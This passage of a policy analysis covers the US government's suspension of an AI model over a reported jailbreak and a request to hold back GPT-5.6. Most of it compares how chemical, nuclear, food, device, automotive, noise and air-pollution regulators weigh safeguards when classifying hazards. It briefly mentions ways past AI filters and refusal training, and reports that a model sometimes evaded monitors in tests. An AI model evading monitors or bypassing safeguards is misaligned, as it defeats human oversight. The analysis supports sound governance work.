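Anthropic also proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak reported in June would score low on at least the first of these. An agreed scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue over, although a company that helps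 write the scale has an interest in which jailbreaks count as serious.

### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that powerful.

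OpenAI agreed and opened the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company objected to making this arrangement the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend networks (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model further, and on 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July.

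A source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide on their own releases. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than advice, because Anthropic had lost its main product within hours of a telephone call two weeks earlier.

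### The executive order on AI and cybersecurity

The official relied on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, a week before Anthropic's release. Trump had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) creates a category of "covered frontier models". Agencies must develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model belongs in the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and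 can help choose those partners.

The order does not mention developers' safeguards in its criteria for which models it covers. Its threshold concerns capability, which suggests that a good filter would not exempt a model. But the order does not specify whether evaluators must test with safeguards off, and outsiders cannot check how they test because the benchmarks are classified. If the NSA tested only a public product like Fable 5, the product's filters could lower its score. The order also selects models on cyber capability alone, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. It sets no standard for releasing the models it covers.

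The White House official told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing, but the text provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement. It also leaves agencies' existing legal powers in place. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence ten days later without formally contradicting the order, though the directive hardly fitted the order's voluntary approach. The order also gave neither company a ready procedure, since agencies had until 1 August to design one.

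### Three readings of the government's decision

The trained models' capabilities alone do not explain the timing of the suspension, although parts of the government's response could suggest that it ignored safeguards. The directive covered both the filtered and unfiltered forms, and it required an export licence even for a filtered conversation with a foreigner. The remark about GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability also fits that reading. But Mythos Preview, with similar cyber abilities, had been in use since April, and Commerce had tested Fable 5 without finding significant concerns, according to people briefed on the discussions. The new development between 9 and 12 June was a report of a way past the safeguards, which would have made no difference if officials had been ignoring them.

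A second possibility is that officials considered the safeguards and judged them inadequate. This fits the trigger for the directive, as well as Sacks's claim that officials asked for a fix, Lutnick's finding on 26 June, and the return of Fable 5 after Anthropic added a classifier. The main evidence against it is Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, either Commerce's own specialists did not share the view behind the directive, or Lutnick required more than they did. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's assessment and had an obvious interest in repeating it.

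There is also good evidence that the government applied no stated rule. It named no capability level or required resistance to jailbreaks. It left GPT-5.5 on the market, although some officials believed that model could do what had alarmed them in Fable 5. NSA officials took no part in the decision, despite the role the new executive order gave their agency. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the directive, but the government cannot easily rule it out without a published standard.

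The second and third readings are compatible, and together they fit the record best. Capability seems to have drawn officials' attention to a model. They then considered its safeguards, including who would have access, when deciding how widely the company could offer it. They handled GPT-5.6 in much the same way. The government never specified what level of protection would be enough, so another developer could not learn from either case what to build before its own release.

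### Criticism of the process

Few of the critics argued that the government should have no power to stop a model. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepted that it must be able to block deployments in extraordinary situations, but said the directive did not follow a consistent, rules-based process, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe deployments if a statute makes the process transparent and ties it to technical facts. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the two June interventions together as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". ARI also complains that no American law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate, and that the leading companies have retreated from their own commitments. On that view, the government was right to examine the safeguards but should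 have had a standard for doing so.

Others objected to the choice of legal tool. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, pointed out that the United States was allowing exports of AI chips to China while denying its leading models to Canadians who hold green cards. An export control restricts users by nationality, which is a poor predictor of who would misuse a model, and it does not stop a domestic criminal from using the same jailbreak. This one also cut off Americans, but only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign nationals. A company that checked passports could have complied and kept serving every American without fixing the reported weakness.

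In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the congressman raised the consequences for other AI developers of what appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers. Those consequences depend partly on whether Congress replaces the process. The FRONTIER Act would put emergency orders in the hands of the Commerce Secretary, while a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would let only a federal judge suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

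## Regulators that classify hazards before counting safeguards

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 without specifying how much credit to give its safeguards. Regulators of older dangers have had decades to work on that question, and in several fields they have operators classify a plant, a food hazard or a piece of software as though some or all of its safeguards were missing. The classification then determines which safeguards the operator must install, test and maintain. Regulators in different fields exclude different safeguards, and they count a few kinds from the start.

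### Chemical plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program for sites that could release dangerous chemicals. Under 40 CFR Part 68 (eCFR, *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*), the program covers a site that has more than a set quantity of a listed substance in one process. For chlorine, that quantity is 2,500 pounds. A plant with excellent scrubbers and alarms reaches the threshold at the same quantity as a plant with none, so an owner who wants to stay below it has to keep less chlorine in the process.

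The owner of a covered site then has to calculate how far a worst-case release would spread. At this step, EPA lets the owner count passive mitigation but not active mitigation. Passive mitigation, such as a building or a dike around a tank, works "without human, mechanical, or other energy input". A scrubber is active because it has to pump liquid through the escaping gas.

Suppose a water-treatment works has two one-ton cylinders of chlorine connected to one process. Its 4,000 pounds put it over the threshold. The worst case concerns the largest single vessel, which holds 2,000 pounds, and EPA has the owner assume that a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes:

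2,000 lb ÷ 10 minutes = 200 lb a minute

If the cylinders are inside a building that would survive the release, EPA's guidance lets the owner apply a factor of 55%:

200 lb a minute × 0.55 = 110 lb a minute

A scrubber that could catch nearly all of the gas would change neither number.

EPA counts passive mitigation only if it can withstand the event that caused the release and still work as intended, so an owner gets no credit for a building that the accident would destroy. This condition suggests why EPA trusts walls more than powered equipment such as pumps and scrubbers. A fire or power failure that leads to a leak may also stop that equipment.

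The worst-case distance helps determine how much the owner has to do. A process qualifies for Program 1, the lightest of three tiers, if the worst-case release would not reach the nearest home, school or other public place, the process has had no accident with serious offsite effects in the past five years, and the owner has coordinated emergency procedures with local responders. A sturdy building can therefore move a process into a lighter tier by shortening that distance, but it cannot exempt the site from the programme.

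Owners can count active safeguards later, in a second analysis required in the two stricter tiers. For each toxic substance, they must analyse at least one accident more likely than the worst case, and they can include a scrubber if it would still work. They can assume typical weather for this accident, whereas the worst case normally assumes a light wind and very stable air, which disperse gas slowly. Owners must also review the safeguards they use or need. By May 2027 they will have to provide backup power for leak-detection equipment, since active safeguards can fail when the power goes out.

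EPA is less strict about written procedures. SCDHEC's *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, a summary from South Carolina's regulator, lists passive mitigation and administrative controls as the only measures a worst-case analysis may count. An owner can rely on a procedure that limits how much chlorine a vessel holds, even though a careless worker could ignore it. The best defence of this exception is that the procedure changes how much chlorine could escape, which an inspector can check. A procedure for responding to a leak would be much harder to verify in advance.

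The programme's other duties have changed repeatedly. In March 2024 EPA added third-party audits, root-cause investigations of incidents, and analysis of safer technologies at some sites, with compliance mostly due by 10 May 2027. In February 2026 EPA proposed revising several of these additions in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). In August the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that the proposal would rescind some of the most significant additions and that a final rule was likely by the end of the year. Owners have therefore been preparing for duties that EPA may remove before the deadline.

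The 2024 additions apply to sites that the programme already covers. EPA wrote the worst-case section in 1996 and last amended it in 1999, so the revisions of 2017, 2019 and 2024 did not change its different treatment of passive and active safeguards.

### Nuclear sites

The US Department of Energy (DOE) classifies its nuclear facilities by the harm that could follow if radioactive material escaped with no controls in place. Its standard DOE-STD-1027 (DOE, 2018) sets out the method. Hazard Category 1 facilities, such as large reactors, could have significant consequences beyond the site, Category 2 facilities across the site, and Category 3 facilities only in the immediate area.

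DOE derives the threshold for each radioactive substance from a dose. For Category 3, it is the quantity that would give someone 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem if released. For Category 2, it is the quantity that would give 1 rem at just under 300 metres. Most facilities hold several substances, so the contractor adds up the fractions:

sum of ratios = (quantity of A ÷ threshold for A) + (quantity of B ÷ threshold for B) + …

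A facility is in the category if the sum is at least 1. Half the threshold quantity of one substance and 60% of the threshold quantity of another would be enough, because 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

This initial calculation is deliberately simple. A contractor who thinks its result is wrong can do a fuller analysis for the final category, but must assume "the absence of preventive and mitigative controls". The analysis can adjust for the material's quantity, form, location and dispersibility, and for the energy sources that could spread it. These adjustments concern how the material would physically behave in an accident, and they can raise or lower the category.

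DOE gives phosphorus-32 as an example. Its Category 3 threshold in the example is 12 curies, a unit of radioactivity, on the assumption that half of the material would be released. In a solid or a water-based solution, a more realistic fraction may be 1%, and the threshold rises in proportion:

12 curies × (0.5 ÷ 0.01) = 600 curies

A laboratory with 100 curies would have a ratio of about 8 under the original threshold and 0.17 under the adjusted one. It could drop below Category 3, as long as direct radiation from the material did not require a lower limit.

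Contractors can also divide a facility into segments if an accident in one could not involve material from another. They can leave out material in sealed sources that meet specified standards for surviving heat and impact. DOE allows this only if the contractor keeps records showing that each source still meets the standard and has procedures for dealing with leaks. A sealed capsule is a safeguard in the ordinary sense, but it gets credit because it is passive, tested and subject to continuing checks.

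DOE doesn't keep the categories completely separate from active safeguards. Contractors may exclude material in some certified transport packages, but DOE recommends that the building's fire-suppression system protect some of those packages from heat. DOE is stricter elsewhere, where a contractor cannot dismiss a physically possible operating accident just because its estimated chance is below one in a million per year. The contractor also cannot call an accident impossible if that conclusion depends on the facility's own safety features.

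The category determines whether DOE's main nuclear safety duties apply, so DOE has a good reason to ignore those features at first. If counting an air filter could bring a facility below Category 3, the contractor would no longer have to meet the requirements that make it analyse and maintain the filter. DOE considers controls in detail after categorisation. DOE's *Facility Safety* (2026), an order approved in August, requires new facilities in Categories 1 to 3 to have several layers of protection. Their most important active safety systems must meet a "single failure criterion", which roughly means each system must still work if one component fails.

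DOE must also approve any decision to downgrade a facility below Category 3, and contractors must ensure that the basis for the decision remains valid when conditions change. DOE once proposed that its regulations should also accept any successor to its classification standard, but commenters feared this would allow changes without public consultation. In *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), DOE said it would make future changes to categorisation through formal rulemaking. An AI law would need similar protection, since an agency could otherwise weaken the test behind a capability threshold without changing the threshold itself.

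DOE's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) left the nuclear rules out of a plan to give other regulations expiry dates, partly because those rules support the federal scheme for compensating people after nuclear accidents.

### Food

Under 21 CFR 117.130, an American food facility has to assess how severe an illness from each hazard would be and how likely the hazard is to occur "in the absence of preventive controls". If the result would lead a knowledgeable person to control the hazard, the facility has to establish a preventive control. This test applies to facilities that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) food rules already cover, and it determines which hazards they have to manage.

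Peanut butter shows why the order matters. Raw peanuts can carry *Salmonella*, and roasting can kill it. A manufacturer that counted roasting before classifying the hazard would find *Salmonella* unlikely in the finished product, and might conclude that the hazard did not need a preventive control. It would then have no duty to manage roasting as a preventive control by setting a minimum temperature, monitoring it and keeping records. The manufacturer could later lower the temperature to save money without noticing that its original conclusion no longer held.

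Once the manufacturer has identified the hazard, it can take full credit for the roaster if the roaster works. It must show scientifically that roasting can control *Salmonella*, monitor the process during production, and take corrective action when something goes wrong. FDA normally expects this validation before the food safety plan takes effect, but a manufacturer that needs real production to show that the control works as designed generally has up to 90 days after production begins. A manufacturer can therefore rely on a planned safeguard for early sales in some cases, but it must still include the hazard in its analysis.

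It can be hard to tell a control from a property of the food. When facilities evaluate hazards, they have to consider a product's formulation, including acidity that can make a pathogen less likely to grow. But FDA lists acidifying food among the process controls that a manufacturer may need to monitor. Data filtering raises much the same problem for AI.

### Software in medical devices and cars

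Software hazards can't be measured by weight, as chlorine can, so FDA's approach to medical device software is a closer match for AI. In June 2023 FDA issued *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, guidance on what manufacturers should send when they seek permission to sell a device. It recommends "Enhanced" documentation if a software fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and "Basic" documentation otherwise. It says manufacturers should make this judgement before they apply risk controls.

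If an infusion pump's software could deliver a fatal dose, it calls for Enhanced documentation even when the manufacturer has added a mechanical limiter that prevents this. FDA then receives a detailed software design specification and fuller test records. The manufacturer has to explain its risk controls at either documentation level, and FDA counts the limiter when it reviews the device's overall safety, so the device can still go on sale.

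IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, offers a respectable alternative to FDA's approach. It also has manufacturers classify software by the harm it could contribute to, but since a 2015 amendment they can take account of risk controls outside the software. The mechanical limiter could therefore lower the pump software's class under IEC 62304, though it would not lower FDA's documentation level. Manufacturers must still assume that the software will fail, and they can't count the software's own protections.

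ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, is the closest parallel to the problem of planned AI safeguards. The standard is voluntary, but carmakers use it widely. Engineers who follow it must leave the system's internal safety mechanisms out of the initial hazard analysis, including mechanisms they plan to add and any that the previous version of the system already had.

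Automotive engineers rate each dangerous malfunction by how severe the injuries could be, how likely the driver is to be in a situation where it would matter, and how easily people could control it. Together, these ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, though some malfunctions fall below A. Level D requires the most rigorous development.

Suppose an electric steering system could turn the wheels sharply at motorway speed. The engineers would probably give the malfunction the highest severity and exposure ratings and rate it hard to control, which makes it level D. They plan to add a monitor that limits the unwanted turn so that almost any driver could correct it. If they counted the monitor when classifying the malfunction, they would rate it easy to control, which would lower it to level B. The monitor, which prevents the accident, would then have to meet only the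 lower standard. Leaving the monitor out of the classification keeps the requirement at D, so the engineers have to build the monitor, or the monitor and steering system together, to that level of rigour.

The same circularity could arise with AI if a developer used a planned classifier to place its model in a lower hazard tier, and that tier then required less testing of the classifier. Under the rule about earlier versions, the biology safeguards that Fable 5.1 inherited from Fable 5 would not have lowered the new model's initial classification.

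ISO 26262 lets engineers consider external measures that are available and sufficiently independent of the system under analysis. For example, a separate stability-control system might make a steering fault less dangerous. The nearest AI equivalent would be a safeguard that the developer doesn't run, such as a DNA-synthesis company's checks on suspicious orders. A legislator who counted such checks would still need evidence that they exist and cover the suppliers an attacker could use.

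### Workplace noise

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, ignores one safeguard, hearing protection such as earplugs, when it decides which employers need a hearing conservation programme. Under 29 CFR 1910.95, an employer must have one if a worker's noise exposure, measured as if the worker wore no hearing protection, averages 85 decibels or more over eight hours.

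Suppose a worker spends a full shift in 95 decibels of noise and wears earplugs with a labelled noise reduction rating of 29. One of OSHA's approved methods subtracts 7 from the rating and takes the remaining 22 decibels off the measured noise, for an estimated 73 at the ear. The employer must still run a hearing conservation programme, because OSHA bases that requirement on the 95 decibels the worker would be exposed to without earplugs.

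Earplugs count when the employer has to show that workers have enough protection. They must reduce estimated exposure to 90 decibels or less for most workers, and to 85 or less for those whose tests already show a significant loss of hearing. The programme also includes annual hearing tests, which can reveal that a worker's earplugs fit badly or that the worker often takes them out. An estimate based on the earplugs' label would miss these problems. If earplugs could exempt an employer from the programme, the employer would no longer have to run the tests most likely to show that the earplugs weren't working.

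If the employer instead encloses the machine and the measured average falls to 84 decibels, the worker no longer needs the programme. OSHA therefore counts measures that reduce the noise reaching the worker, including ones that are not passive, such as shorter shifts near the machine. A planned enclosure does not count, because employers measure the noise workers are exposed to now.

Some workplace regulators have less freedom to ignore protective equipment. EPA had assumed in its chemical-safety reviews that workers do not use it. According to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026), a federal appeals court rejected that assumption in September 2026 for cases where the record indicates that workers do use it.

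### The common pattern

| Field | What the operator classifies | Left out at first | Counted from the start | Where other safeguards count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Quantity for coverage, then worst-case release | All safeguards for coverage; active ones in the worst case | Limits on quantity; passive measures in the worst case | Likelier accident scenarios and safety reviews |
| DOE nuclear sites | Consequences of an unmitigated release | Preventive and mitigative controls | Physical form, separation and qualifying sealed containers | Facility design and safety analysis |
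| Food | Severity and likelihood of each hazard | Preventive controls | Formulation and other features of production | The food safety plan |
| Medical-device software | Harm from a software fault | Risk controls | Intended use | FDA's review of the device |
| Car electronics | Severity, exposure and controllability of a malfunction | Internal safety mechanisms, planned or inherited | Independent external measures | The safety design that follows |
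| Workplace noise | Measured exposure | Hearing protection | Anything that lowers the measured exposure | Checks that workers have enough protection |

In each field, an operator must look for hazards before relying on the equipment that controls them. The regulator or standard can then require evidence about that equipment. This order matters even when the analysts are honest, because companies have a commercial interest in the classification.

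Most of these classifications estimate risk before most safeguards, much as Google DeepMind does when it assesses inherent risk. They are not pure measures of hazard in the sense of ISO/IEC Guide 51, because food manufacturers estimate how likely contamination is and car engineers consider how often drivers meet dangerous situations. An AI threshold could therefore take account of how many people might attempt an attack and still leave out the filters meant to stop them.

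Other regulators give safeguards more weight at the beginning. In air-pollution permitting and environmental screening, they can take account of controls that the operator has yet to use. Classifying hazards before counting safeguards is common where a failed safeguard could kill or injure people, but it isn't universal.

### How well the comparison fits AI

An inspector can weigh chlorine, but AI evaluators have to infer a model's capability from tests that may understate it. This makes a hazard threshold for AI less reliable than one for chlorine. Counting safeguards doesn't remove the uncertainty, because an estimate of residual risk starts with the same uncertain capability and adds an uncertain judgement about the safeguards. Poor measurement is a better argument for adding a safety margin than for counting safeguards. It is also a better argument for using something countable, such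 as training compute, to decide who has to run the tests, though compute tracks danger much less closely than pounds of chlorine do.

Engineers also have long records of how pumps, valves and alarms fail, yet EPA and DOE still mostly leave active equipment out of their first assessments. This makes the case for leaving out newer AI safeguards look stronger. But AI developers can test their safeguards more easily. They can attack a classifier thousands of times, while no plant owner would release chlorine thousands of times to test a scrubber. The public bounty on filters like Fable 5's produced a lot of evidence this way. However, this evidence becomes outdated when attackers find a better method or the developer changes the model, while the way chlorine behaves stays the same.

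Thresholds for AI misuse also differ from rules for hazards like chlorine because they are mostly about people who intend harm. When DOE's analysts consider why workers might make a series of unlikely errors, they include a wide range of motives "short of intent to cause harm". A filter that misses one in 1,000 ordinary harmful requests might miss every request from someone who has found the right wording. Average failure rates are therefore less informative for AI than for industrial accidents, and letting them lower a classification is riskier.

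AI harms resemble accidents more closely when a model causes them without anyone asking it to, but the safeguard may then have to withstand the model itself. EPA gives credit for a wall only if it would survive the event that causes the leak. A regulator who applied that condition to AI would want to know how well monitors work against a model that is trying to evade them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitors.

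EPA's distinction between passive and active safeguards is also useful for AI, with some adaptation. Classifiers, account checks and misuse monitoring are active, because they depend on the developer's computers or staff. Refusal training resembles a passive safeguard because it is part of the model and needs nothing else to operate. But it often fails EPA's other condition, which is to withstand the event, because the event here is a deliberate attempt to bypass the refusal training or train it away.

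Data filtering is more like keeping less chlorine on the site, at least when it holds up as well as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. An AI version of EPA's worst case would give full credit to few other safeguards in use today. It would also give developers a reason to remove dangerous knowledge where they can. This incentive is weaker in cybersecurity, because defenders as well as attackers use the ability to find serious flaws, and a developer that removed it would lose much of what customers want.

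EPA's worst case is finite because a 2,000-pound cylinder of chlorine cannot release more than it holds, so regulators can use it to distinguish a remote site from one beside a school. AI has no comparable ceiling, since one set of weights can run in many places at once and its users can attempt many kinds of harm. If evaluators had to assume the worst possible user and no safeguards, they might put every capable model in the top category, which would make the classification useless for setting priorities. Legislators can avoid this by naming a specific task, such as attacking a hardened system, and a baseline for comparison. The lack of a ceiling also makes it more serious to wrongly exempt a model because of a safeguard, since the harm if that safeguard failed could exceed what any chlorine cylinder could cause.

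The consequences of classification may matter most when legislators borrow from these regimes. A chemical plant above the threshold can keep operating, a food manufacturer with a *Salmonella* hazard can keep selling peanut butter, and a device that requires Enhanced documentation can reach the market. These companies have to do more analysis, keep more records and show that their safeguards work. The regimes are therefore good precedent for leaving safeguards out of an AI threshold that leads to testing, reporting and audits. They are much weaker precedent for leaving safeguards out of a threshold that automatically bans a model's release, because the developer's safeguards could then never count.

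## Regulators that count safeguards under conditions

Some regulators let safeguards bring an activity below a threshold, and courts have spent decades working out what the operator must prove first. American air-pollution law has the most developed rules on this. Environmental assessment rules differ between the European Union and the United States, and even between two EU directives. For workplace chemicals, EPA stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment, then proposed to resume assuming it. A federal court has since ruled against the agency for not taking the equipment into account.

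### Potential to emit

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant has heavier duties if it is a "major" source of pollution. For the permits that new plants need in areas with clean air, a plant is major if it emits, or has the "potential to emit", at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year in 28 listed industries or 250 tons in any other industry. EPA calculates this potential by assuming that the plant runs at full capacity every hour of the year.

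Suppose a cement plant, which has the 100-ton threshold, would emit 300 tons of dust a year with no controls. Its owner fits filters that catch 90% of the dust:

300 × (1 − 0.90) = 30 tons a year

The plant is major at 300 tons but not at 30, so its status depends on whether the filters count.

EPA's 1978 regulations defined a plant's potential to emit as what it could release at full capacity without control equipment. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that definition and held that EPA had to consider the expected performance of control equipment designed into the plant. The judges thought Congress had aimed the permits at plants that were large enough to bear the cost and responsible for most of the pollution, a description that hardly fits a cement plant whose actual emissions are 30 tons.

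EPA still needed to tell a filter that would run from one the owner might switch off to save money. In 1980 it decided to credit a control only if it was "federally enforceable", meaning the federal government could take the owner to court for not using it. This is an early version of an enforceable limit, a restriction or safeguard that a regulator or court can compel the operator to keep.

The decision in *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific* (1987) depended on how a permit worded its limit. The company made waferboard, a building panel, at plants in Colorado, and argued that its state permits kept it below the threshold. The trial judge was willing to count limits on operating hours, or on how much material a plant burned or produced, because inspectors can check these fairly easily. But the judge refused to count a limit that only capped the tons emitted, because it would be virtually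 impossible to verify or enforce. If the cement plant's permit contained only a promise to stay under 100 tons, its potential emissions would still be 300 tons.

In *National Mining Association v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit considered who must be able to enforce the limit. The case concerned hazardous air pollutants, for which Congress defined a major source by its potential to emit "considering controls". The court held that EPA had not justified its refusal to credit state and local controls that were clearly effective, but it did not require EPA to credit ineffective ones. Under an interim policy from 1996, EPA accepts limits that a state or local agency can enforce legally and in practice.

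The cement plant therefore counts as emitting 30 tons a year if its permit requires the owner to run the filters whenever the kiln runs, monitor whether they are working, and keep records. Because the threshold covers a whole year's emissions, a short breakdown matters little. An hour without filters adds about 62 pounds of dust, and the filters would have to be off for more than a quarter of the year to push the plant over 100 tons.

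Regulators call such a plant a synthetic minor source, because it would be major without the enforceable limits on its emissions. An owner can also get this status without any control equipment. A limit of 2,800 operating hours would bring the cement plant's potential emissions down to about 96 tons. If the owner later gets a limit relaxed and that makes the plant major, EPA's regulations require the full permit review that the limit had avoided, as though construction had not yet begun.

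Owners apply for these permits before they build, so the filters in the calculation often don't exist yet. American air law has therefore credited planned safeguards for more than forty years. But an unbuilt plant emits nothing, and the owner must legally run the filters from the day it opens.

The arrangement depends on well-written permits. EPA's inspector general reported in 2021 that some synthetic-minor permits did not follow the agency's guidance on enforceable limits, and called for more federal oversight. The rules for changes to plants that are already major have also been weak on enforceability. In 2024 EPA proposed that owners calculating whether a project will significantly increase emissions could count only enforceable decreases.

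### "Once in, always in"

A control can also bring an existing major source below the threshold, which is a problem if the owner installed the control only because the source was major. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* explains this problem for hazardous air pollutants such as benzene. A plant is a major source if it could emit 10 tons a year of one of these pollutants or 25 tons of any combination. Major sources have to match the emission control of the best-controlled plants in their industry, under what EPA calls Maximum Achievable Control Technology (MACT) standards. Meeting these standards often brings a plant below the thresholds, and if the plant then stops counting as major, its owner no longer has to meet the standards.

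EPA prevented this in May 1995 with a policy known as "once in, always in". A plant that was still a major source on a MACT standard's first compliance date had to keep meeting that standard permanently. One reason was to make the reductions last, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026).

Suppose a plant would emit 60 tons of mixed hazardous pollutants without controls, and MACT equipment cuts this to 3 tons. If the owner can leave the major category by accepting an enforceable limit of 24 tons, the plant may be able to legally emit eight times as much as it did with the equipment. The limit keeps the plant under the threshold but does not preserve the further cut from 24 tons to 3.

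EPA withdrew the policy in January 2018. It argued that Congress had set no deadline for a plant to stop being a major source, so a plant that accepted an enforceable limit on its emissions could be reclassified at any time. EPA adopted this view as a regulation in November 2020. It estimated that the change would increase hazardous emissions by 919 to 1,258 tons a year, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

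In September 2024, under President Biden, EPA restored part of the old policy. Plants could still reclassify, but those subject to major-source standards for seven pollutants that persist and build up in living things had to keep meeting those standards.

Congress overturned the 2024 rule the following year with *Public Law 119-20* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which President Trump signed on 20 June. The office of the law's sponsor, Senator John Curtis, gives the votes as 52–46 in the Senate and 216–212 in the House. Supporters of the repeal argued that the policy removed the reward for cutting pollution. One told the House that a facility stayed in the major category even if it invested heavily in reducing its emissions (Congressional Record, 2025).

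That is a fair objection to the 1995 policy, which gave owners less reason to redesign a process to get below the threshold. It is weaker against the 2024 rule, which covered only seven pollutants. Many plants had also cut emissions because MACT standards required it, so they needed no further incentive.

EPA formally reinstated the 2020 rule on 2 January 2026. Congress used the Congressional Review Act for the repeal, and the Act bars EPA from issuing a rule substantially similar to the repealed one unless Congress authorises it. In November 2025 the D.C. Circuit put on hold a separate challenge to EPA's revised definition of potential to emit for hazardous pollutants.

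### Screening projects for environmental harm

Environmental authorities often use a short screening to decide whether a project needs a full assessment. The EU's Habitats Directive, which protects listed wildlife sites, requires a full assessment unless the authority can rule out a significant effect on a site. After that assessment, the authority can normally approve the project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be safe.

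*People Over Wind* (C-323/17, 2018) concerned a cable to connect an Irish wind farm to the grid. Work along the route could have washed silt into rivers that support the rare Nore pearl mussel. Consultants for Coillte, the state forestry company, recognised this risk but concluded that the planned protective measures made a full assessment unnecessary. The group People Over Wind and Peter Sweetman, an environmental campaigner, challenged the decision not to carry one out.

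The EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may not consider measures intended to avoid or reduce harm to the site when they screen a project. The judges reasoned that if a project needs such measures, it would probably affect the site significantly without them. Authorities are meant to use the full assessment to analyze precisely whether the measures work. Counting them earlier could let developers avoid that analysis, and could deprive the public of its right to take part.

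Authorities can count mitigation in the full assessment, but the court is strict about promised measures there too. In *Grace and Sweetman* (C-164/17, 2018), the developer of another Irish wind farm planned to manage land so that hen harriers, a protected bird, would have enough habitat over the life of the project. The court held that authorities may rely on a measure only when it is sufficiently certain to help prevent harm, and this plan's benefits lay in the future.

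The court later narrowed what authorities must leave out at screening. *Eco Advocacy* (C-721/21, 2023) concerned an Irish housing development whose drainage would remove contaminants from surface water. The court ruled that authorities can consider such a feature if it is standard in projects of that kind and the developer would include it whatever its effect on the protected site. This rule is sensible, but it gives developers a reason to present protective measures as ordinary design.

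The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive covers a much wider range of projects and takes the opposite approach to screening, in that planned safeguards can let a project avoid a full assessment. Some projects, such as oil refineries, always need an assessment. National authorities can screen many others case by case, and since a 2014 amendment developers have been able to describe measures "envisaged to avoid or prevent" significant harm. If the authority decides no assessment is needed, it has to state those measures.

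Even so, a vague plan may not be enough. *R (Champion) v North Norfolk District Council* (2015), decided under an earlier version of the directive, concerned barley silos and a lorry park near a protected English river. The council had decided that the project didn't need an environmental impact assessment while the plans for keeping polluted water out of the river were still unfinished. The UK Supreme Court held that this was unlawful but let the planning permission stand because the flaw had made no practical difference.

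American agencies also give credit for planned mitigation. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to write a full environmental impact statement for an action with significant environmental effects. The agency can skip that statement if a shorter assessment leads to a finding of no significant impact, and courts have long let agencies base that finding on mitigation. In 2011 guidance, the White House Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to rely on mitigation only if they had the authority and could expect the resources to carry it out. It also told them to monitor important measures, and to consider further review if the measures failed and the agency still had a decision to make.

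The council added requirements for enforceable mitigation and monitoring to its regulations in 2024, but rescinded the regulations in 2025. Mitigation and monitoring requirements now depend largely on each agency's own procedures. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference in environmental reviews. That probably makes a weak promise of mitigation harder to challenge.

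These regimes differ partly because of their wording. EU legislators expressly invited developers to describe mitigation under the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive. The Habitats Directive does not mention mitigation at screening, so the court relied on the directive's purpose.

The consequences of skipping the full assessment also differ. Under the Habitats Directive, a project that skips it also avoids the strict test for approval. The other EU directive and the American act mainly require authorities to study the effects and consult the public, after which they can approve a harmful project. A screening mistake under these two laws is still serious, but it doesn't remove a legal bar on harming the site.

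American agencies also have a practical reason for crediting mitigation. A full impact statement takes time and money, so an applicant may agree to protect a river to avoid one. The agency would lose this bargaining power if mitigation could never affect whether a full statement is required. The agreement protects the river only if someone makes sure the applicant carries it out.

### Protective equipment for chemical workers

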